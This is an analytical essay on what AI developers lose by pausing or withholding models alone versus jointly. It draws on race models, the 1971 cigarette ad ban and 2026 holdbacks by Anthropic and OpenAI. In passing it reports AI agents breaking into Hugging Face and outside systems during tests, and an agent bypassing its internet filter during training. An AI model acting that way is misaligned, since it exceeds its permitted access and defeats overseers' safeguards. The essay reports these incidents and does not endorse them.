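The last column changes at two cutoffs. Below (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.5 here, either firm would abandon a joint pace, because it could guarantee itself more by racing forever. Above (1 − g)α, which is 1.0, a firm with a lead gains by keeping to the safe speed for a while even if its rival never stops racing, so there is no equilibrium in which both always race. The second cutoff is higher because a firm that slows down alone gives up growth without slowing its rival. Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

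A firm in this middle range can lose by slowing down first. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, with the same parameters, the leader starts at the threshold with a capability of 0.20 and the follower has 0.10. If the leader slows to the safe speed until the follower catches up, and both then race, the leader's value is 0.3396, which is 1.5 percent less than the 0.3448 it gets by racing from the start. If the follower also keeps to the safe speed once they are level, the same calculation gives the leader 0.370, about 7 percent more than racing. The follower gains about 36 percent, because it also closes the gap.

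Firms can also hold each other to a joint pace by threatening to race forever after any breach. Fudenberg and Koh show that, if the hazard never rises above the upper cutoff, this threat keeps both firms to the joint pace if and only if pacing together is worth at least as much as racing together. If the matched cost is positive, both firms would rather race than keep the agreement, so the threat would not deter them. Fudenberg and Koh assume that each firm can see what the other is doing.

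Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, because firms that pace give up less growth. If g is 0.9 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. With no risk of disaster, pacing then costs the firms about 5 percent instead of 20 percent. Developers' spending on safety research can therefore make a later slowdown less expensive and the models safer.

However, the parameters describe a slow-growing industry. Only the ratios between the rates matter, so if r stands for a discount rate of 10 percent a year, the profits of two racing firms grow by 3.3 percent a year and the effective hazard is 3 percent a year. A faster-growing industry gives up more by pacing. If pacing cut yearly profit growth by 20 percentage points, the firms would gain from slowing down together only if the effective hazard from racing were above about 20 percent a year for as long as such growth lasted. Developers who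 expect rapid growth and think a disaster is unlikely would find a joint slowdown expensive.

In this model, firms lose only their own profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted some of society's losses. Governments have more reason to count them. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to pause or race toward superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all economically relevant work. A state that races accepts a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of experts. The model sets the value of winning safely at 1 and allows the loss from a catastrophe to be larger, since it could include human extinction.

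Roussel and colleagues' results resemble Fudenberg and Koh's three cases. If the states think a catastrophe would do relatively little harm, the only stable outcome is a race, and the temptation to race is greatest when they are nearly level. If they think it would do more harm, they face an assurance game. If they think it would do still more, each pauses in its own interest. Roussel and colleagues also find a range in which the leading state pauses while the weaker one races, because the weaker state sees a chance to overtake. If winning the race brings a smaller advantage, pausing becomes attractive at a lower level of harm.

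A moratorium can therefore serve each state's own interest, though Roussel and colleagues think there is currently little room for one. Their preprint has not been peer reviewed, and the 15 percent comes from surveys with widely varying results. Still, the comparison suggests that a government could gain from a joint slowdown at a level of risk where companies that count only their profits would lose from one.

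### The 1971 ban on broadcast cigarette advertising

Nobody has yet measured what a joint slowdown costs AI developers, but economists have studied the cigarette industry, where every company had to give up the same way of competing. Congress banned cigarette advertising on American television and radio from January 2, 1971. A 1979 Cato Institute article presented the ban as a case of an industry using regulation for its own benefit.

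If cigarette advertising mainly persuaded smokers to change brands, each company had to advertise because the others did, and all of them would have saved money if none had. *The Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban On Behavior* (1999) supports that premise with estimates of supply and demand in the industry. Advertising had no significant effect on total demand before or after the ban, but it did stimulate competition before the ban. In the two-firm model, this means β was close to α.

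*The effect of marketing regulations on efficiency* estimates the saving from yearly data for 1963 to 2002. It compares what the industry spent on labor, materials, capital and several kinds of advertising with the cheapest combination that could have produced the same output. Before the ban, about 70 percent of the marketing budget went to broadcasting, although the most efficient amount was zero. The average score for excess cost fell by about 48 percent after the ban. In a regression that controls for changes in demand and costs, the ban accounts for an 82 percent fall in the excess that came from a poor mix of spending. But the data cover only eight years before the ban, and the regression treats every year from 1971 on as affected by it, so other changes after 1971 may explain some of the improvement.

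Lower costs do not necessarily mean higher profits, because companies may pass the savings on to buyers. Eckard (1991), in *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban*, compared several measures of competition before and after the ban and concluded that the ban had reduced competition. He also found a significant increase in industry profits, according to the literature review in *The effect of marketing regulations on efficiency*. The same review reports mixed results from event studies, which measure how share prices respond to news. Mitchell and Mulherin (1988) found that the industry benefited, while Johnson and colleagues (1991) and Lamdin (1999) found no evidence that the ban raised the returns on tobacco stocks.

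Any gain to the tobacco companies may have come from the end of anti-smoking advertisements as well as from spending less on television. From 1968 to 1970, the Fairness Doctrine required broadcasters to air one anti-smoking advertisement for every four cigarette advertisements, according to *Re-interpreting the effect of an advertising ban on cigarette smoking*. Both kinds of advertisement went off the air in 1971.

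Qi (2011), in *The Impact of Advertising Regulation on Industry*, notes that the industry's advertising spending fell sharply just after the ban but passed its old level within five years. The published version attributes 74 percent of the increase to how competition in the industry developed and 26 percent to learning. AI developers who stopped training larger models could likewise spend much of what they saved on competing harder in other ways, such as building better products around their existing models.

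The critics' worry about established companies also has some support. *Effects of a Television and Radio Advertising Ban* (1986) found that smokers stuck to their usual brands significantly more after the ban, which would make it harder for a new brand to win them over. It also found that demand had become more sensitive to price, so the companies still faced some competition.

The parallel between tobacco and AI is weakest for new demand and for buyers. Tobacco companies could stop advertising on television and keep selling the same cigarettes to about as many people. A pause in AI development delays the product itself, so developers would lose sales to customers who need a better model, and those customers would have to wait for it.

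## What developers lost by holding back alone in 2026

Congress made every tobacco company stop advertising on television and radio on the same day. No such rule applied in 2026 when Anthropic and OpenAI each held back a model or stopped some of their training, and at least some rivals carried on. These episodes are the most direct test so far of whether most of the cost of holding back is business lost to rivals.

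### Anthropic's four months with Mythos

Mythos is a class of Anthropic models that are unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Amodei revealed in a post on X on October 21 that the company had such models in February but did not offer them to everyone until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defense could use them. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he wrote, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026).

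Amodei was answering a critic, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had listed nine ways Anthropic behaved like a company that only wanted to win. 新智元's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), a Chinese account of the exchange, says Calvin's charges included $500 billion in computing deals and quiet changes to the company's safety commitments. Amodei replied with nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially. He therefore had a reason to make the sacrifice look large, and he did not say how much money it cost.

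Anthropic did have a lead over its rivals. It published test results for Mythos Preview, the version it gave to partners, on April 7. The table compares some of these results with the best rival scores listed in R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured*.

| Benchmark | Task | Mythos Preview | Best listed rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Harder software engineering | 77.8 | 57.7 (GPT-5.4) |
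| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 93.9 | 80.6 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Working from a command line | 82.0 | 75.1 (GPT-5.4) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | Expert-level questions | 56.8 | 44.4 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 94.5 | 94.3 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

Anthropic had almost no lead in science questions but a very large one in programming. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers are the customers who rely most on models close to the frontier, so leaving the programming lead unused was expensive.

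*Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates how far Mythos advanced beyond Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6. It compares the models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The analysis estimates that the horizon rose from about 12 hours to 87, or 2.86 doublings. At the earlier pace of one doubling every three months, that would have taken more than eight months, but the two models were announced two months apart. However, the 87-hour figure is extrapolated from a general index of capability. The research nonprofit METR, which measures time horizons directly, considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026).

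Rivals kept releasing models while Anthropic held Mythos back. Meta released Muse Spark the day after Anthropic published the Mythos results, though it scored below the best models from Google and OpenAI. By June, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, skeptics were pointing out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. When Anthropic began selling a Mythos-class model to the general public on June 9, it had lost some of its advantage, which fits what Amodei wrote.

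The loss is not visible in Anthropic's sales. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* collects the run rates that Anthropic reported, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year: $14 billion in February, more than $30 billion in early April and more than $47 billion in May. The run rate more than tripled while the public could not buy the company's best model. On June 2, a week before the model's release, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) still placed Anthropic ahead of OpenAI, largely because of its early focus on business customers.

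Growth this fast rules out a collapse, but Anthropic might have grown even faster with Mythos on sale. How much faster depends partly on its computing capacity. R&D World suspects that a shortage of machines also influenced the decision to restrict Mythos. Three days before the announcement, Anthropic had stopped subscribers from using Claude through certain outside agent software, and its chat service had been available only 98.73 percent of the time over the previous 90 days, or about 27 hours of downtime. If Anthropic had no spare machines, selling Mythos would have meant serving less of something else, so withholding it cost less than the size of the lead suggests.

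Withholding the model may also have brought in business. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus wrote that Anthropic had "played the media like a fiddle" by calling a model too dangerous and then selling it with some guardrails added. If he is right, free advertising made up for part of what Anthropic lost by waiting, but it is difficult to tell how many customers it gained or lost.

Any delayed loss would have appeared in the summer. Anthropic's revenue for July to September was $16.8 billion, up 45 percent on the previous quarter, which thezvi considered disappointing by the company's standards. He attributes the slowdown to unpopular Opus releases, concerns about how long Anthropic keeps customers' data from its Fable model, OpenAI's strong new model and perhaps the season. He does not mention the months when Mythos was off the market. Its absence could have contributed, because a company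 choosing a supplier in April could not choose Mythos, but the quarter had too many other problems to measure that effect.

### OpenAI's pauses and the model it shelved

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The paused training was reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to prepare the models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) adds that the company's largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until August 28. Six days later, OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship.

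OpenAI and Anthropic, the two closest competitors in the industry, held back some of the same work at about the same time in August, without any agreement. Anthropic suspended some cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning after discovering that its own models had broken into outside systems during tests, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Whatever OpenAI lost to Anthropic that month was probably less than it would have lost to a rival that kept working at full speed.

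The September pause was broader. On September 20 an agent in a training run got around the filter that was supposed to keep it off the internet. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. It promised to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. On September 28, after its researchers raised safety concerns, it also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to the timeline in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October.

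OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models that autumn. Freedom Bunker's hostile news roundup, *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), notes that Google introduced four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. In his commentary on Anthropic's prospectus, thezvi wrote that Anthropic clearly had the best model available and would keep that position at least until OpenAI released its version 6.2.

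OpenAI may have fallen behind for reasons unrelated to caution, although that looks like the loss a developer would expect from holding back alone. Anthropic had released Opus 5.5, the model he was praising, on September 22, before OpenAI shelved anything. OpenAI's August pause also did no obvious harm, since thezvi thought OpenAI had done better than Anthropic that quarter. None of these accounts includes a figure for the losses from the pauses.

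On November 30, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, described the danger in general terms when they called for industry-wide safety standards. They argued that without such standards, a more careful company would lose out to competitors that ignored the risks, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). OpenAI had recently held back on its own, and the statement is evidence of what it fears, but a company that wanted rules for its rivals would say the same thing.

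### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic first disclosed its delayed training run to investors, in the prospectus (Form S-1) it filed on October 26. It said it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Its risk factors included a warning, quoted by Tech Trenches, that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. Anthropic would bear these losses if it held back and its competitors did not, but it presents them only as a possibility.

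Amodei's November 30 essay said the training delay would last at least six weeks and added alignment to the reasons for it. The essay also announced a hold on general releases, which will last until Anthropic gets better at detecting misuse. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei argued that six weeks is "substantial" because American developers are usually a few months apart at most and seldom lead Chinese ones by more than six to 12 months. A developer with a three-month lead would give up nearly half of it by pausing for six weeks.

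Anthropic continued smaller research projects during the delay, which Amodei expects to make up for some of the lost time but far from all of it, UA.News reports. Its customers did not notice a gap, because the November 9 models came out during the delay. Google's Gemini 4 Neon followed nine days later and ranked first on an index of coding agents, according to Google. If Neon took customers from Anthropic that month, the training delay was not the cause, because Neon was competing with models Anthropic had already released.

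The delay will affect sales when the successor model comes out late, probably well into 2027. If Anthropic's revenue keeps growing by 45 percent a quarter, all of that growth comes from new models, and a six-week delay sets the whole path back by six weeks, revenue would be roughly 16 percent lower at any later date. At July-to-September sales, that is about $2.6 billion a quarter. The real figure should be lower, because older models also win new customers and the smaller research projects recover some time. The calculation leaves out customers who move to a rival in the meantime, which is the loss the premise is about.

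Investors reacted well to the essay, at least on the day. Anthropic's shares closed at $106.45 on November 30, up 15.9 percent. The company had sold them at $83 when it listed on November 19, and the price had fallen below that the week before the essay appeared, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. Tech Trenches concludes that investors did not see six weeks as a cost.

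The share price is weaker evidence than that. The index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, so funds that track them had to buy the stock, as Tech Trenches notes. More importantly, the delay had been public for five weeks. Everyone who bought shares in the listing could read in the prospectus that Anthropic had postponed a training run for more than a month, so the $83 price already reflected any loss they expected from it. The new information on November 30 was the hold on releases, the waiting period for new models and Amodei's ideas for legislation, and investors may have liked the last of these.

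Critics doubt that the delay was a sacrifice. Freedom Bunker reprints a post accusing Amodei of missing his schedule by six weeks and then presenting the delay as "heroic moral restraint". Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, but accepts that the company moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That risk is better evidence of the delay than of its motive, because a company also has commercial reasons to protect its weights from theft.

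### Fourteen days alone, 60 to 90 days together

Anthropic has chosen to wait 14 days before it uses a new model in capability research, though the wait does not apply to work on alignment, safety and security. Amodei wants Congress to impose a longer wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier developer and to let a government agency extend it.

The obvious explanation is that a developer loses more with each day of waiting when its rivals do not wait. Anthropic has a strong reason to think so. According to thezvi's reading of its prospectus, the company told investors that using AI to improve AI is central to its plans and that it would lose to its rivals if it failed at this. The waiting period slows that work. Reuters took the gap between the two numbers as a sign of the pressure on developers to satisfy investors and keep pace with rivals.

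The two-firm model shows how much business stealing the gap would imply. In that model, a matched pause costs about 1 − β/α times as much as a lone pause of the same length. If Anthropic were willing to lose the same amount in either case, the joint wait could be longer than the lone one by a factor of

joint wait ÷ lone wait = 1 ÷ (1 − β/α)

Sixty days is 4.3 times as long as 14, and 90 days is 6.4 times as long. These ratios give a β/α between 0.77 and 0.84, so about four fifths of the cost of waiting alone would be business lost to rivals. That share is higher than the usage data from Azure and OpenRouter suggested.

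The estimate is probably too high. It assumes that Anthropic would give up no more for a joint wait than for its own, but a joint wait does more good because it slows every frontier developer. A company that cares about that would accept a longer joint wait even if its losses from waiting did not depend on what rivals did. Amodei also says that Anthropic may lengthen its own wait, and if it settles on 30 days, the same formula gives a β/α of 0.5 to 0.67.

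The two waits may also cover different models. According to UA.News, the legal wait applies to a new model that is significantly more powerful, and such models would be rarer than those that advance the frontier at all. Developers could bear a long wait more easily once a year than every few months.

Both waits delay progress by less than their length suggests, because researchers can still use older models. METR spent from August to October inside Anthropic and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with perhaps 80 percent of the increase due to AI's help with research. If so, Anthropic would work at 60 percent of its current speed without AI, and would lose 5.6 days of progress in 14 days, or 24 to 36 days in 60 to 90. The waiting period forbids only the newest model, so the true losses should be much smaller. Anthropic may have picked 14 days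 because it was an easy place to start.

A less flattering explanation is that Amodei wants the law to require more than his own company does because the law would hurt others more, as The American Conservative argues about his proposals in general. This would explain a long wait for the whole industry and a short one for Anthropic as well as the matching argument does. But a waiting period before models can help build their successors would most burden companies that already rely on AI for their research, and Anthropic says it is one of them.

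### Whether restraint pays for itself

Amodei calls his strategy the "Race to the Top", in which one developer shows that a safe practice is possible and competition then leads others to copy it. He therefore does not think that a responsible company simply loses money to careless ones. Anthropic has long held this idea. In 2023, Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reported the company's belief that leading on safety required building advanced models, not just writing about them.

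If the strategy works, the company bears the cost alone only until rivals match its commitment. It may also gain something in the meantime. Amodei's main evidence is the effect recruits have on rivals. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice won them over. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. In 2025 he told Fortune that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025).

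Zvi, who writes the newsletter thezvi, likes the recruiting method but doubts the evidence. A candidate who wants a job at Anthropic has to fit its culture, so he may cite a safety practice as his reason for choosing it even if it wasn't, and mislead the rejected company about how much recruits care. Recruits can also leave. Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 for its safety reputation and resigned in September. According to The State of AI, he told the Wall Street Journal that the safety work there is sincere but hard to protect when competitors are moving. His account supports the premise, and it comes from inside the company that had the most to gain from its reputation.

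Anthropic has been more cautious with investors about whether customers reward safety. It wrote in a draft of its prospectus that it believed the market would reward reliable and secure systems, but that the returns on its safety spending were unclear, according to Business Today's *‘Resist shutdown, conceal info’*. In his list of costly decisions, Amodei wrote that rivals sometimes use Anthropic's strict biological safeguards as a sales argument against it, Constantin reports. This is business stealing caused by a safety measure, though again without a figure for the loss.

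The best documented part of the argument is that developers copy each other's safety practices. Other leading developers copied Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and in 2026 OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators. The practices that spread most easily seem to be those that require little sacrifice. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes how Anthropic itself released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 without first defining the next level of safeguards, which its original policy had promised to do. No rival held back a model in response to the withholding of Mythos, and Google was still releasing models when Anthropic postponed its training run. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved in tests, and Anthropic's example had little to do with the decision.

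The race to the top also limits how much restraint a company can show. Amodei told Calvin that the strategy works only if the company is at the frontier, though he writes in his November essay that a company in second place can still have some influence. A developer that falls far behind because it was careful loses much of its power to get others to follow. So the strategy depends on developers losing little when they hold back alone. Zvi's more basic objection is that a leading company also makes its rivals develop faster, and that the standard they are racing toward is still far too low.

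### Why no case isolates the cost

Measuring what Anthropic lost by withholding Mythos when its rivals did not hold back would require knowing what would have happened if it had released the model earlier, which nobody can observe. Even the date of that earlier release is uncertain. Anthropic would have tested the finished model before selling it anyway, as developers do, so only part of the four months was a sacrifice. The comparison would also need to hold everything else constant, including the shortage of machines and rivals' releases.

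The losses from holding back alone in 2026 are hard to measure partly because some rivals held back too. Anthropic and OpenAI both restricted training in August. According to Freedom Bunker, people familiar with both companies said in late November that each was keeping back models far more capable than any it had released. If that is true, the two leaders were matching each other to some extent while Google was not. Their losses that autumn lie somewhere between what they would have lost by holding back alone and what they would have lost if all their rivals had done the same, but nobody knows where.

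Timing also makes the loss harder to measure. Withholding a finished model affects sales at once, but delaying a training run affects them only when the model would have been ready. By then the developer will have released other products, changed its prices and faced new competitors. Anthropic's first quarterly results as a listed company will therefore contain almost no evidence of how the six-week delay affected sales.

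The companies also control the evidence. Only Anthropic knew when it had planned to start pretraining and when it first had a Mythos-class model, and OpenAI decides when its safeguards are good enough to resume. Each can choose which date to count from. A company that wants credit for a sacrifice can call an ordinary delay a pause, while one that worries about its investors can call a real pause routine. Outside evaluators with access to training schedules could establish the dates, but not how much the company would have earned without the pause.

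Usage records of the kind Demirer and colleagues used could show the business stealing more directly. If they covered February to June 2026, they would show whether programmers using Opus 4.6 moved to GPT-5.5 while Anthropic kept Mythos back, and how many returned after June 9.

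## How many rivals must match, and how likely they are to

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both held models back while Google kept releasing them. The two-firm model cannot describe that situation because it includes only one rival, which either pauses or races. A company with several rivals needs to know how much of its competition has paused and how much probably will.

### The matching share

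Each rival has a weight equal to its share of the competition a developer faces, so the weights add up to 1. The matching share, m, is the combined weight of the rivals that hold back. If OpenAI accounts for half of the competition Anthropic faces and is the only rival to pause, m is 0.5.

The profit function in Fudenberg and Koh, exp(αA − βB), has one rival with capability B. It can cover several rivals if B becomes the weighted average of their capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh do not make this extension, so the results below are not theirs. Suppose all companies start level and a pause lasts T units of time. If everyone races, the developer ends up earning exp((α − β)T). If it pauses together with rivals whose weights add up to m, the remaining rivals raise the average by (1 − m)T, and the developer earns exp(−β(1 − m)T). Dividing the second amount by the first gives the part of its profit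 that it keeps, so it loses

loss = 1 − exp(−(α − βm)T)

The table uses α = 2 and T = 0.1, as in the two-firm examples.

| Matching share m | Loss, β = 1.9 | Loss, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 14% |
| 0.9 | 3% | 10% |
| 1 | 1% | 9.5% |

These figures show no critical number of rivals. With β = 1.9, each additional tenth of the competition that pauses reduces the developer's loss by about 1.7 percentage points, and the loss halves if rivals with slightly more than half of the weight join the pause. With β = 1, the loss halves only if every rival joins, because much of it is new business that nobody wins during a pause.

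The weighted average may understate the loss for a developer with one determined rival. If customers buy the best model available, a single close competitor that races can take them all, however many others have paused. With four equal rivals, three of which pause, the formula gives a loss of 6 percent when β = 1.9, but the developer would lose the full 18 percent if only the best rival mattered. Demirer and colleagues found that most firms with several models send over 90 percent of their use to one of them, which points toward the higher figure. But a lone racer might not have enough machines to serve everyone who wanted to switch, as Anthropic's trouble keeping its chat service running in the spring of 2026 suggests. The real loss probably lies between the two figures.

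### Which rivals count

A rival's weight depends first on whether it sells to the same customers. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10 percent as much as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. If OpenAI and Anthropic earned equal amounts and had no other competitors, the Chinese companies would make up a sixth of the competition that either faced. With β = 1.9, a pause that OpenAI matched and the Chinese companies ignored would cost Anthropic about 4 percent.

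Revenue understates how much Chinese developers matter as rivals, though, because most of them let anyone download their best models, and a free model can take a customer from Anthropic without earning its developer anything. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reported that many users had already moved from expensive frontier models to cheaper ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro. However, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* predicts that American companies would lose revenue in a slowdown but says the money would not necessarily go to Chinese ones.

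The weights also differ between products. ChinaTalk judges that Chinese developers are closest to American ones in agentic coding, where a model writes and tests software by itself. They also seem to have learned most from American models in this area, partly through distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs. Programmers are among the customers who most want the best model, so a developer that depends on them should probably give Chinese rivals more weight than their revenue suggests.

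A rival's lag matters most for customers who want the best model. They have no reason to leave a paused developer until someone else has a better model, so a rival six months behind cannot win them during a six-week pause. Customers who only need a good enough model may leave for a trailing rival at any time, particularly if its model is cheaper.

Amodei's November essay puts the leading American companies within a few months of one another, with Chinese models usually no more than six to 12 months behind. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Epoch also estimates that open models, many of them from the same Chinese companies, trail the best closed models by about four months. The shorter gap matters more to anyone planning a pause, because customers can switch to whichever rival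 catches up first.

Epoch AI dates models by their public release. ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their strongest models internal for months while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. That correction matters much less for estimating lost sales than for judging which country is ahead, because customers cannot buy a model that has not been released.

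All these figures are backward-looking. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes how long ago the leader was where the follower is now from how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present position. How long a leader can pause without being caught depends on the second gap, which nobody can observe in advance. The two gaps are equal if the follower progresses as fast as the leader did, but METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before suggests that they may differ. If a leader built a six-month lead at double speed, a follower moving at the old speed would need a year to reach the leader's present position.

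A developer that trails the leaders may also slow down if they stop, because some of its progress depends on theirs. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that American developers' roughly sixteenfold advantage in computing power should give them a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation recovers about half of it. ChinaTalk suspects that Chinese companies catch up further in other ways, such as by buying training data for a fraction of its original price a few months after American companies bought it. If American developers stopped producing new models, these gains would eventually end.

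Chinese developers could therefore match part of an American pause without agreeing to it. In the extended formula, a rival that continues at 60 percent of its normal speed counts as 40 percent matched, so a rival with a weight of 0.2 would add 0.08 to m. Anthropic and OpenAI have made distillation harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its safeguards have reduced harvested data by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the safeguards keep working, Chinese companies will lose much of this help even without a pause, and the average gap since 2023 will become a poor guide to the next gap.

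### Six weeks and one year

Which rivals have to join depends on how long the pause lasts. The table assumes that followers keep advancing as fast as the leaders did at the same stage.

| Rivals | Lag behind the leaders | Six-week pause | One-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other leading American developers | Rarely more than a few months | Those less than six weeks behind could overtake | Nearly all could overtake |
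| Chinese developers | Seven months on average, never less than four | None could overtake | Most could overtake |
| Developers of open models | About four months | None could overtake | Most could overtake |

For a six-week pause, a leading developer mainly needs the one or two American companies closest to it to pause too. For a one-year pause, it needs practically everyone to join, including Chinese companies and those that publish open models. An open model also remains competition after its developer joins a pause, because anyone who has downloaded it can keep using and adapting it.

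Repeated pauses can add up to a long one. Three six-week pauses in a year total 18 weeks, or a little over four months, the smallest gap Epoch AI has found between American and Chinese models. A developer that considered each pause separately would not notice that together they had used up its lead.

Amodei accepts a limit of this kind. He wrote in September that if democracies slowed down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. She thinks anxiety about China will keep people asking for a larger one. She also argues that many of the advantages they attribute to China would matter little during a slowdown. For example, cheap electricity cannot replace the advanced chips that Chinese companies lack.

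Some people want a slowdown far longer than any estimate of the lead. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and therefore probably an international agreement.

The length of a pause can be a poor measure of how far it sets a company back. Lifland's group modeled Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining, with other research continuing, and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. One reason may be that pretraining is now a small part of the work. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that it would take 7 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power by late 2026, down from 67 percent in early 2024.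 If Lifland is right, Anthropic hardly needed its rivals to match the delay. But his model doesn't forecast sales, and customers may still have to wait six weeks longer for the next model.

The waiting period that Amodei wants Congress to impose would take up more of the lead. In the same model, a wait of 60 to 90 days between finishing an AI model and using it in capability research would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to five months. Lifland generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. On that assumption, the delay would be about as long as the smallest gap between American and Chinese models, so the waiting period could need Chinese participation, while a six-week delay to a training run does not.

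### Guessing what rivals will do

A developer usually has to decide whether to pause before it knows m. It can calculate an expected matching share by multiplying each rival's weight by the probability that the rival will pause, then adding the results. If it has four rivals of equal weight and thinks each is 80 percent likely to pause, the expected m is 0.8, and with β = 1.9 it should expect to lose about 5 percent.

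If customers all go to the best model, the developer avoids the large loss only when all four rivals pause. If the rivals decide independently, the chance of that is 41 percent, and the expected loss rises to 11 percent. If they always act together, so that either all of them pause or none does, the expected loss falls to 4 percent. A developer that fears one holdout should therefore care as much about whether its rivals influence one another as about how willing each of them is to pause.

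Whether any firm pauses can depend on how likely firms think their rivals are to pause too. In the assurance game with a 25 percent shared loss, a firm should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 64 percent likely to do the same.

### Endorsements, actions and refusals

Public statements would justify assigning most of the American companies a high probability of matching. Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for an industry-wide slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" an hour after Amodei's September essay appeared, and Altman and Hassabis backed the essay the same day. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Altman also said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety.

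An endorsement requires almost no sacrifice, as David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, pointed out within hours. Berkowitz reported that Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace the frontier without waiting for the government and said that otherwise everyone would know the proposal was "another bid for regulatory capture". Anthropic partly met the challenge in November. OpenAI has matched Anthropic's promise on outside evaluators, but nobody has promised to match its training delay. Google released a new model during the delay, which is better evidence of Google's likely conduct than Hassabis's post is.

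OpenAI is harder to judge. It stopped much of its own work that autumn, which reduced the competition Anthropic faced and so raised m, whatever the motive. But it stopped because its agents had misbehaved, which shows that it will respond to its own accidents. It may still carry on when a rival pauses as a precaution.

Rivals also have to believe a pause is real before they can respond to it. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted the news on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether Anthropic had already finished pretraining its next models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an insider would expose a deception on that scale. A competitor that shares the first reader's doubt has little reason to slow down.

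Meta's intentions are less clear. Senior staff signed the 2026 staff statement, but chief executive Mark Zuckerberg was not among the four company leaders who backed pacing on the day of the essay. Meta's Muse Spark scored below the best models from Google and OpenAI in April, so what Meta does matters less to a leading developer during a short pause than during a long one.

President Trump has refused to slow down AI development. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) cites a Reuters report in which he said that "whoever wins AI wins". His refusal does not prevent companies from pausing voluntarily, but it makes Washington less likely to compel a reluctant company to join, or to seek the agreement with Beijing that a one-year pause would need.

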